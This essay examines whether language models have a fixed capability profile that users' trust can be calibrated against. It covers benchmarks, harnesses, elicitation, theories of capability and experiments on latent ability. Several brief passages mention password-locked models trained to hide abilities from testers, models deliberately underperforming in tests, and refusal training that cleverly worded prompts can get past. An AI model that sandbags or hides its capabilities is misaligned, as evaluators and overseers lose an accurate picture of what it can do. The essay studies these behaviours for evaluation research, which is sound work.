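# Whether language models have a fixed capability profile against which users' trust can be calibrated

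## What trust calibration compares, and what goes into a model's score

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Engineers first studied it in people who worked with autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. Researchers now apply the idea to large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. A person overtrusts a system when they expect more of it than its performance warrants, and undertrusts it when they expect less. To tell which is happening, a researcher must compare a measure of the person's trust with a measure of the system's performance, called the reference score.

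For language models, the reference score is the hardest part of this comparison to establish. The same model can pass or fail the same task depending on how the user words the request, what software surrounds the model, how much computing it may use and who is using it. A capability profile describes how well a system does on each kind of task. If a language model has a fixed profile, researchers can in principle find it and compare users' trust with it. Otherwise, they need one or more other definitions of "overtrust".

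### Calibrated trust

Studies of language models still build on the account of trust in Lee and See's 2004 paper. *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behavior that may follow from trust, such as engaging an autopilot. A pilot who trusts the autopilot may still not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on.

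Lee and See worried about both misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse, which is rejecting what automation can do. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators lost much of the benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them.

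Their picture of calibration is a graph with the automation's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse; below it is what Lee and See call distrust, which leads to disuse. (For language models, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, prefer the word "undertrust", to stress the opportunities that overcautious users miss.)

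Appropriate trust requires resolution and specificity as well as calibration. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and it is poor when a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. A person's trust has high functional specificity if they trust each function of a system according to how well that function works, and high temporal specificity if their trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

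If a gas alarm is right 90% of the time, so that 90 of every 100 alarms are real leaks, an operator who expects about 90 is calibrated. An operator who expects 99 and shuts the plant down at every alarm without checking overtrusts it, and one who expects 50 and ignores its alarms undertrusts it. If the plant has a second alarm that is right only 60% of the time, and the operator estimates their accuracy at 80% and 75%, the operator's trust has poor resolution because a 30-point gap in accuracy produces only a 5-point gap in trust. If the first alarm's 90% is an average of 98% for methane and 82% for carbon monoxide, an operator who trusts every alert at 90% is right about the average, but that trust lacks functional specificity.

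The example works because the 90% figure is stable and anyone can calculate it from the alarm's log. It is the same for the day and night shifts, it will be about the same next month unless something breaks, and nobody can raise it to 99% by changing how they query the alarm.

Lee and See acknowledge that bad weather and poor maintenance degrade the performance of real automation, and they advise designers to show users how past performance depended on the situation. But a designer can list conditions like these and test the machine under each. In Lee and See's model, an operator's mistakes in setting up a machine affect whether a person who intends to rely on the automation actually does so, whereas the setup of a language model changes how capable the system is.

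Some AI systems still offer a stable reference. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom the output of a classifier that separates melanomas from harmless moles. The researchers generated all the outputs in advance, from images with known diagnoses, so no participant could change the classifier's answer by rephrasing the question. Each participant judged 15 outputs, and the researchers could compare that person's ratings with the classifier's accuracy, both overall and on those 15 cases. Even a fixed classifier therefore had more than one possible reference score, and the choice mattered because the set of 15 cases people received explained substantially more of the variance than what the researchers had told them about the system beforehand.

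A chatbot has no equivalent of an alarm log against which to check a user's trust. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT and its plausible but false answers. One participant put their trust at 90 to 95%. Another gave 100% where an error would do no harm and 70 to 80% where the answer had to be correct. (If trust is an expectation of accuracy, higher stakes should lead a person to check more without changing their trust.) It is unclear what these are percentages of, since two thirds of the respondents used a free version and the rest a paid one, for tasks ranging from polishing their own sentences to replacing a search engine.

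### How a test score comes about

The nearest thing to an alarm log is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. *sudo L7* (2026), a recent example, tests whether coding agents can act like staff engineers, who are senior members of a software team. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools. The leaderboard shows one percentage for each model, but that percentage depends on much besides the model.

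A model's score depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces, and on how those weights are run. Several companies may host the same downloadable model, and *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, found that the score depended on the host for every open model it tried. Some hosts cut answers short. In one case, a setting for how hard the model should reason never reached the host, so three supposedly different levels performed alike.

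The score also depends on the prompt, the text that the model receives. The team behind *sudo L7* has reworded about half of its requests since launch, mostly for tone. No wording is neutral. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with 198 questions, and found four different sets of instructions and default temperatures (a setting for how random the model's output is) ranging from 0 to 1. In its own runs, Epoch AI keeps each model's default temperature and leaves the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, empty. This is a reasonable convention for comparing models, but users of a consumer chat product rarely use a model configured this way.

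The harness is the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools and memory and runs its steps. Many authors call it a scaffold. In *sudo L7*, Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex, each the developer's own harness, while models such as Kimi and GLM ran in the open-source OpenCode. Each row on the leaderboard therefore describes a model and harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about agent tests generally, and *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, names its agents after their models but warns that the harness "is part of what we measure". An evaluator can instead run every model in the same harness. Epoch AI considers that usually good enough for comparing models, but thinks that finding out what the best systems can do requires testing the leading products.

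The harness also supplies the model's tools. During a *sudo L7* attempt, the agent can reach nothing online except the service that runs the model, so it cannot look anything up on the web. Reasoning effort, a separate setting, controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The leaderboard lists this setting for every model except Qwen 3.8 Max, because the benchmark does not pass it to the harness that model ran in.

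A model's score also depends on the budget it is given. An attempt at a *sudo L7* task may last five hours, while other tests cap the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) combined larger token budgets with repeated chances to resubmit an answer, all in one simple harness. It presents its results as a conservative lower bound because better ways of using the same computing power might have raised them.

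The number of attempts matters in two ways. *sudo L7* gives each model three attempts per task and averages them, which only makes the estimate steadier. Other rules change the quantity itself. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *q*, then

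$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = q^k.$$

If an agent succeeds 75% of the time, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making programs run faster, reports the median of three runs for some agents and a single run for others. On a pass-or-fail task, taking the median of three runs would raise the same agent's expected score from 75% to 84%.

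Last, a score depends on what the grader counts as success. In *sudo L7*, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion marked as crux or critical. The benchmark also computes a partial-credit score, but the leaderboard leaves it out. Such choices can create or erase differences between models. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scored published runs of eight benchmarks. On one, ALE-Bench, contest scores separated the top ten agents, but all ten tied when they were graded only on whether they matched the median human, even though nearly half of the runs beat that human. In *FrontierCS 2*, most runs that ended with a higher overall score than the human reference solution still failed because they missed a threshold on one measure. A grader can also be too narrow. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed"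 by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

There is no settled standard for what goes into a model's score. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST released as a draft for comment in January 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Elicitation

A score depends on the model and its configuration, which is everything else that affects the score: the prompt, harness, tools, reasoning effort, budget, and number of attempts. Elicitation is the effort to find a configuration in which a model performs well. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says the aim is to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities in order to understand its capability profile. The two verbs differ, because enhancing a model may add something to it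 rather than only unlock what is already there.

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines that sort failures by how easily a tester could fix them. Some failures are "spurious", such as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the agent submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Testers should fix these and rerun the task, or may even count the run as a success. Others are "real", such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, and have no obvious fix. In between are tradeoffs, where a fix for one set of tasks hurts performance on another. For example, an agent that checks every step carefully avoids mistakes but may run out of budget. METR offered the scheme as informed guesswork and had not confirmed that the categories are natural. The categories matter because a model's "true" capability would be what it can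 do once the spurious failures are fixed, and because tradeoffs suggest that no single configuration need be best for every task.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given configuration and its score in the best one known. If a model solves 60% of a set of tasks in a plain chat window and 85% in the best harness anyone has tried, the gap is 25 points. If somebody then builds a harness that reaches 90%, the gap for the chat window grows to 30 points, though neither the model nor the chat window has changed. In a companion report, METR (2024) suggests adding a safety margin to test results to cover capabilities that later improvements might reveal.

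A safety margin makes sense for someone who wants to know the worst a model could do, but it is less clear that an ordinary user's trust should include one. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers, as summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires elicitation that matches both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. Matching both may well require two configurations, each with its own score.

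### Which score should trust match?

Write *p*(task, model, configuration) for the probability that a model, in a given configuration, succeeds at a task. The grader's criteria belong to the task, since they define what success is. The leaderboard figure in *sudo L7* is then an estimate, from 180 attempts, of an average over its 60 tasks with the configuration held still:

$$\text{score}(m,c)=\frac{1}{60}\sum_{t=1}^{60}p(t,m,c),$$

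where *t* is the task, *m* the model and *c* the configuration. For the gas alarm, *c* hardly matters, and one can drop it. For a language model it can decide whether a user trusts too much or too little. Imagine a lawyer who expects a model to answer 75% of questions about a contract correctly. In a harness that searches the whole file, the model gets 90% right, and in a chat window with pasted extracts it gets 60%. The lawyer undertrusts the model by one figure and overtrusts it by the other, without having changed their mind about anything. So the question is which *p*, if any, a user's trust should match: the one from the published test, the best one known, the one for the user's own setup, or an average over the setups that people commonly use.

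"Fixed" can mean three things here. A profile is fixed across configurations if it stays the same when the prompt, harness or budget changes. It is fixed across users if different people get the same performance. This is doubtful even when they have the same software, because they write their own prompts. The UK AI Security Institute notes that malicious users vary widely in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing they can afford, and there is no reason to think honest users vary less. A profile is fixed over time if this month's figure still holds next month.

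Stability over time is hard to check, because tests change along with products. *Accelerate Bench* does not compare scores between its versions 1.0 and 1.1, which differ in their task statements and verifiers, in the harness for two models, and in the reasoning effort for two others. Stability over time is also separate from stability across harnesses, since a downloaded model in a locked harness could perform identically for years and still do much better in a different one.

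The gas alarm has a fixed profile in every one of these ways. For language models, there are four views. The first is that capability is fixed in the model and testing uncovers it. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* adopts a simple form of this view as a working assumption and gives each model a single capability number, much like a chess rating. The second is that capability belongs to the model and its harness together, so the weights alone have no profile. The third is that capability depends on who is using the model, so two customers of the same product would have different reference scores. The fourth and most skeptical view is that users' trust should not be calibrated to a capability at all.

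## The view that capability is fixed in the model and testing uncovers it

People who hold this view can accept that a model's scores vary. They claim that only its performance varies, while the underlying ability stays fixed after training. The lawyer's two figures, 90% in the harness and 60% in the chat window, would then be two imperfect measurements of one ability. That ability would be a stable target for users' trust, even if nobody had measured it well yet.

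### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. Tired people stumble over sentences without forgetting their grammar. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, reword the distinction so that it does not require a model to "know" anything. Performance is how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics can perform badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers testing language models mostly consider the first possibility, so they explain away successes and take failures at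 face value.

A test can hide an ability by also requiring some other skill. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf describe, asked models which is the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences, without asking a question. The probabilities often gave better results, so having to answer a question was probably masking the models' grasp of grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that if language models have a competence at all, it is most naturally identified with these probabilities, and prompted answers are the performance. This would make it hard to calibrate users' trust against that competence, because users of a chatbot see only the answers.

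Too little computation can also hide an ability. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, but it can do more when it writes out intermediate steps. An experimental model called Huginn can repeat an internal step as many times as the tester chooses without writing anything. In one puzzle, someone needed larger jars for some glow sticks, and the model had to choose whether the jars or the glow sticks were "too big". With the same weights and the same puzzle, it favored the jars after a few repetitions and the glow sticks, the correct answer, after more. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the model had the competence all along, though their definition leaves open how much computation counts as ideal.

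The most convincing case comes from small transformers that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers found a general method for adding inside these networks while memorized answers were still degrading their results, so the mechanism itself was evidence of competence. In most other cases, researchers infer competence from a higher score under another configuration, and someone who doubts the distinction between competence and performance can reply that the higher score is just another performance.

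Researchers also disagree about which task demands are separate from the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance on letter-string analogies. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, performance fell, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which models do badly unless they can run Python code. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues. They treat a demand as separate from the ability if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its normal successes. Applying this rule requires knowing which parts those are, and outsiders usually don't know that about a large commercial model.

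### Harding and Sharadin's analysis

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of capability is already assuming some theory of what capability is. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer such a theory, which is the most careful version of the view that capability belongs to the model.

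They define "the model" as only the core function that training produces, which takes a list of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. Everything else is a background condition: the code that splits text into tokens, the rule for picking a token from the scores, the prompt, any content filters, and any outside program that runs code the model has written. These conditions are roughly what a configuration covers. A query is one instance of the task, such as the pair 23 and 34 for addition. Many prompts can express the same query.

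Harding and Sharadin use an imaginary expert, Kevin, who can supposedly tell Ming vases from forgeries, to explain what an account of ability must do. One correct verdict could be a lucky guess, so the account must require reliable success over a range of vases. Similarly, a program that picks every token at random will occasionally answer any question correctly, but it would be odd to say that it can answer questions. Kevin also does not lose his ability when the room is dark or he is distracted, so the account must separate having an ability from showing it. Finally, the account must rule out success by coincidence. Kevin might have seen these very vases before, with their labels, or he might be sorting battered vases from pristine ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be battered.

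A model can do well on a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as answering yes when the two shared many words. Its performance dropped on examples designed to defeat the shortcuts. GPT-4 had memorized most of a standard set of causes and effects that researchers were using to test its causal reasoning.

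The definition that meets these requirements is conditional. A model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across queries, it succeeds at X when it "tries". A model tries to do X, in this thin sense, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. No intention is needed. Harding and Sharadin state this in words, but one can approximate it as a probability:

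$$m \text{ can do } X \iff \text{for some } c,\ \Pr(\text{success}\mid \text{it tries},\, m,\, c)\ \text{is high across queries for } X,$$

with *m* and *c* as before. Suppose a model receives 100 sums, declines to answer 40 and gets 57 of the other 60 right. Its score is 57%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts, so on this analysis it can add. Someone who needed all 100 answers still has only 57. Harding and Sharadin accept that people often care how frequently a model will actually do something, and they recommend reporting its tendency to try as a separate figure.

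A tester checks whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input and watching the output. The output should change when the edit matters to the task and stay the same otherwise. Suppose the prompt is "What is 23 + 34?" and the model outputs 57. If the tester replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding should give a different number. If the tester instead replaces the + sign with "plus", it should still give 57.

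If the user precedes the same sum, 23 + 34, with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model will output 57 again and a grader would mark it correct, but the output will stay at 57 when 23 becomes 24. If the instruction is to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model may happen to output 57, but rewording the prompt without changing the sum will probably produce a different number. Neither output is an attempt at addition. However, a model that gives 56 for 23 + 34 however the user words it, and 57 for 24 + 34, is attempting addition and getting it wrong.

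The full procedure is to run many queries under several sets of background conditions, discard every output that is not an attempt, and check whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. This helps distinguish between methods of elicitation. A few worked examples in the prompt mainly get the model to attempt the intended task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it attempt them less often but leaves most of the underlying abilities in place, so a cleverly written prompt can sometimes elicit them. A model may also underperform in tests on purpose, in which case its low scores would be poor evidence of what it can do.

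The procedure does not settle every case. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the tester has almost nothing irrelevant to vary. If the tester throws out most of the outputs, the remaining successes are weak evidence. Training might also work so well that a model never tries to produce hate speech under any prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest adding a condition from the philosophy of human action, that some action leading to success must be practically available to the model. For a model that produces text, that means an output it has a reasonable probability of producing, which again depends on the configuration.

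If having an ability means succeeding under "some set of background conditions", one successful configuration establishes it, but no number of failed ones can rule it out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) calls a capability hidden from a tester if some prompt elicits it but the tester doesn't know which one. The paper describes models trained to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a weak one otherwise. A tester without the password would see only the weak model's performance. So even if capability is fixed, a careful test generally gives only a lower bound on it. Because the elicitation gap is measured against the best known score, it can also understate how far a score falls below what the model could do.

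### Experiments on latent ability

If the view is right, small changes that teach a model nothing should sometimes produce large gains. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, found such gains with puzzles about family relationships. Each of 500 puzzles came in two versions, one in ordinary words and one in made-up words that the puzzle defined. For example, one puzzle said that Julia and Ben are siblings and that Ben is a parent of Eric, then asked what Julia is to Eric. Its other version stated the same facts using "wug" for siblings and "nuk" for parent. The answer to both is "aunt". When four models answered without visible working, all did better with ordinary words, by 5.4 to 35.6 percentage points.

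In a follow-up with distracting extra facts, Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that anyone can download, solved 92.0% of the ordinary puzzles and 56.4% of the made-up ones. The gap was again 35.6 points, by coincidence. When the prompt listed the 15 permitted answers, the scores were 95.6% and 91.6%, a gap of 4.0 points. When the model had to answer with a letter that stood for a relationship, the gap was 0.4 points. Guessing can't explain the improvement, because picking blindly from the 15 answers on the puzzles the model had missed would have added only about 3 points to the 56.4%. The list contained no information about the family in question and the weights were the same, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to solve the puzzles.

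Letting the models reason at length had a similar effect in the main test. With a nominal budget of 512 reasoning tokens, each of the three models that Pashby ran locally had scores on the two versions within 1.2 points of each other, mainly because the models got much better at the made-up one. But with only 32 tokens, all four models did worse on the made-up puzzles than with the reasoning channel switched off, perhaps because the limit cut them off before they had finished working.

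Pashby concludes that the competence these models show "is not indifferent to presentation", which is more cautious than a believer in fixed competence might like. The models might combine family relations reliably but read the definitions unreliably, and the experiment cannot isolate either step. The results for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, are harder to explain as a single ability obscured by unfamiliar words. It did 11.6 points better with ordinary words in the follow-up, but 9.8 points *worse* with them when it was given the list of answers. If unfamiliar words had merely obscured the ability, removing that obstacle should have closed the gap, and it is not obvious why the gap should reverse. Part of this model's trouble in the main test was also with the form of the answer. Only 253 of its 500 answers to the made-up puzzles were permitted terms, and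 many of the others were words such as "sister" that the grader did not accept. METR would probably call some of those failures spurious.

Other researchers look for latent ability by changing the weights as little as possible. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) compares this approach with full fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. Language models usually have billions of parameters, so training 100 of them more plausibly gives access to a skill the model already had than stores a new one.

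Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) pushed this further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7.6 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and adjusted only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model's average score across six math tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which brought it to 55.2%. The paper's better-known result is a score of 91% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but this is less informative because the starting point is unclear. The text gives it as 76%, while a table gives 88.2%, a baseline taken from earlier work.

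Twenty-six bytes cannot hold much mathematics, so the rest must come from the original weights. It is less certain whether those weights contain an ability to solve the problems or remembered answers. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and on GSM8K Qwen needed fewer trained parameters than Meta's Llama at every scale. If the small change helped the model recall answers, Harding and Sharadin would count its success as a coincidence.

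There is a further difficulty, which Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, set out. Before training, a model with a latent ability and a model without it can get exactly the same score. Afterwards both may have improved. To tell eliciting from teaching, they measure how much a model has to learn from its training data. The better a model predicts a correct answer, the fewer bits it takes to encode that answer with the model's help. Their measure adds up how many more bits each training example cost when the model first met it than a new example costs the finished model:

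$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right],$$

where the first term is the cost of the answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ just before the model trains on it, and the second is the finished model's average cost on new examples. Suppose the cost per answer starts at 5 bits and ends at 1. If it falls to 1 after a single example, the total is 4 bits, and the model probably needed only a hint. If it falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the total is about 2,000 bits, which looks more like teaching.

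*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to several model families on tasks ranging from arithmetic to reading comprehension. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and a single example was sometimes enough to elicit much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. This is good evidence that a model can have a latent ability before further training brings it out.

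The number of parameters that must be trained to bring out an ability is weaker evidence that the amount of ability is fixed. That number depends by definition on the training algorithm, which can matter a lot. Training 13 parameters, Morris and colleagues reached 91% on GSM8K by reinforcement learning but only 83% by having the model imitate worked solutions. The number also needs a baseline. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) notes that how fully a model can learn a behavior varies with the model and the behavior, so it divides each result by what unrestricted training achieves and compares the model with similar ones that the researchers believe lack the behavior. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, the share of the performance gap that training recovers follows a smooth S-shaped curve as the number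 of trained parameters grows, with no obvious point at which training stops uncovering ability and starts adding it.

Harding and Sharadin would not accept fine-tuning as a direct test of a model's capabilities. They identify a model by its parameters and architecture, so changing even 13 parameters produces a different model. If the change takes few resources, what the new model can do is indirect evidence about what the old one can do.

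### How much of "fixed" survives

The definition requires success only in some background conditions, and those conditions can include a tool that does much of the task. Suppose a model copies 23 and 34 into a calculator and repeats the result. Its output changes when the numbers change but not when the wording does, so the model passes the test for trying. Because the calculator counts as a background condition, the definition implies that the model can add, even though the calculator did the addition.

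Harding and Sharadin anticipate the crude form of this problem, in which the prompt contains the answer. A model that repeats an answer from its prompt isn't trying to add, and a tester can expose it by changing the question while leaving the planted answer alone. A tester could likewise rig the calculator to return wrong sums. But Harding and Sharadin vary the prompt in their addition example, not the tools, and it is far from clear how one would rig a modern harness that searches files, runs tests and sends the model back to fix its mistakes. The same problem underlies the argument over the shuffled alphabet. The model could draw the analogy all along if a Python interpreter removes an irrelevant obstacle, but not if the interpreter supplies part of the reasoning.

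Harding and Sharadin reply that a sufficiently complex harness creates a new model. For example, they would treat software that chains together many calls to a language model as a change to the architecture. More generally, if every evaluation of a model keeps some piece of the surrounding software the same, it makes sense to count that piece as part of the model. They regard the choice of boundary as "largely conventional" and would base it on what is most useful for evaluation.

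That is a sensible reply, but it gives away much of what "fixed" seemed to promise. Leave aside the condition about trying, and write *C* for the set of configurations that count as background conditions. A model's capability at a task *t* is then roughly its best result within that set:

$$\text{capability}(t,m)=\max_{c\,\in\,C}\,p(t,m,c).$$

This number is the best result across all configurations in *C*, so it doesn't change when a user switches between them. The profile is fixed only because it is defined this way, and it changes when *C* does. The lawyer's model answers 60% of questions correctly if *C* contains only chat windows, and 90% if *C* also includes the harness that searches the file. If the harness is complex enough to create a new model, there are two models, one at 60% and one at 90%, and this view becomes hard to distinguish from the view that capability belongs to the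 model and harness together.

Current harnesses are not clearly part of the model or separate from it. *sudo L7* ran Claude models only in Claude Code, so within that benchmark the harness is always the same and should count as part of the model. Other testers run the same weights in simpler software, so the harness should no longer count as part of the model once their results are included.

A profile of best results may also describe performance that no user ever gets, because the best result on each task can come from a different configuration, as METR's tradeoffs suggest. Suppose a careful setup scores 90% on short tasks and 60% on long ones, and a hasty setup does the reverse. The model's profile would then be 90% on both. A user whose trust matched that profile would overtrust either setup on one kind of task.

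Harding and Sharadin mostly describe whether a model has an ability, but calibrating trust requires knowing how much of it the model has. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks. Success depends on how the model's level compares with the demands of the task, and a higher level always helps. A list of such levels would be a capability profile, and trust could be calibrated to it if the levels stayed the same across configurations. Whether they do is a statistical question that can't be settled by definition. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, assumes much less. It holds that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

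So there is still a stable, useful fact about a model for each choice of *C*. Somebody who wants to know whether a set of weights could ever help to build a weapon should make *C* as wide as possible and look for the maximum, but an ordinary user is asking about one product.

Harding and Sharadin distinguish a model's general ability from its deployment-specific ability. To test the latter, the tester uses the kinds of queries the product will receive, holds fixed whatever the developer controls, and varies only what the user can change, which in a web application is usually the prompt. A model can have either ability without the other. A model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to write hate speech, but the product lacks it. An auction house that only ever receives vases Kevin has already seen can safely employ him to spot forgeries, even though he has merely memorized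 those vases.

Deployment-specific ability is much closer to what a user's trust should match, and it differs between products even when the weights are identical. But it still assumes the best available prompt. Suppose a company offered Gemma 4 31B, with its reasoning switched off, to people who define their own terms for family relationships. A user who listed the permitted answers in the prompt would get 91.6% of Pashby's harder puzzles right, while a user who didn't think to list them would get 56.4%. The deployment-specific ability would be at least 91.6%, because any user could type the list. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a particular person can do with it, and they leave the second question to other work.

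## The view that capability belongs to the model and its harness together

Harding and Sharadin allow that a complex enough harness creates a new model. On the second view, this is the normal case. Weights do nothing until software feeds them text and acts on the output, so only a model running in a particular harness has a capability profile. The lawyer in the earlier example is then choosing between two systems, one at 90% and one at 60%, and it makes no sense to ask which figure is the model's own.

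### How the harness enters a score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, base their argument on how an agent test runs. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. The model's only part is to return text when the harness prompts it. The harness builds each prompt from the bug report, some standing instructions, a list of tools and a record of what the agent has done so far. It then works out whether the model's reply is a final answer, a tool request or malformed text. It also runs the tools, handles errors, shortens the record when it gets too long, and eventually ends the attempt.

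Zhang and colleagues write the model's part as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c(s_t)),$$

where $s_t$ is the full state of the attempt at step *t*, *c* is the harness's rule for choosing what to show the model, $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $a_t$ is its output. The model never receives $s_t$ itself. If the harness drops a test result from step 3, the model cannot use it at step 40, however capable it is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovering from errors and staying coherent over a long task are properties of the harness, and that no better model can make up for a harness that gives it no feedback. The second claim seems too strong. A model that writes down the right things before the harness drops them will do better under the same rule *c*, and the results on ARC-AGI-3 below suggest that newer models do.

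Their main example is SWE-bench Pro, a test of long software engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SEAL, a standardized harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The top six models in SEAL scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points, about twice the gap between the best and sixth-best models in SEAL.

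That comparison somewhat favors the harness, because taking the top six models from any leaderboard selects models with similar scores. Including a much weaker model would have widened the range. Zhang and colleagues restrict their thesis to long tasks and to models of similar strength for this reason, and they acknowledge that different teams with different budgets built the public harnesses. In their own controlled comparison, on a related test, the harness also mattered more than the model.

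People read a score like 55.4% in three incompatible ways. Someone comparing models across papers takes it as a property of the model, but the same model also scored 45.9%. Someone following the field's progress takes it as a measure of how much of the benchmark AI can now solve, and could wrongly attribute the rise from 45.9% to 55.4% to a better model. Someone choosing a product takes it as a property of the agent, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues consider only the last reading well-defined.

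They agree that separating model from harness is artificial in deployment, but argue that anyone who wants to rank models must still isolate what the model contributes. They therefore ask evaluators to disclose the harness and either hold it fixed or vary it systematically. Their concession about deployment matters more for trust calibration than their recommendation, because users deal with deployed systems.

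### What ARC-AGI-3 asks

The most discussed case of a harness changing a score is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Each turn, the player sees the grid and takes one action, such as pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player must find out what the actions do, guess what counts as winning, and carry what they learn into harder levels of the same game.

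The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a fairly good human tester needed by the number the AI system needed, and squares the result:

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

If the human took 10 actions and the system took 100, the system gets 1% for that level. If the system took 20, it gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. A system that forgets what it has worked out and has to explore again therefore scores much lower, even if it eventually wins.

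There are 25 public games and two private sets of 55. ARC Prize tests commercial models on one of the private sets, which it calls semi-private because the games pass through the developers' servers. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

ARC Prize deliberately ran these tests with almost no harness because it believed that "future AGI systems will not need task-specific external handholding". It also had some evidence that such help doesn't generalize. It hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. So even a profile of Opus 4.6 and the Duke harness together would need a separate figure for each kind of game.

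The official test did not measure the model's weights alone either. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that a commercial model could be using its own tools behind the API (the interface other software uses to call it), and that outsiders cannot see whether it is.

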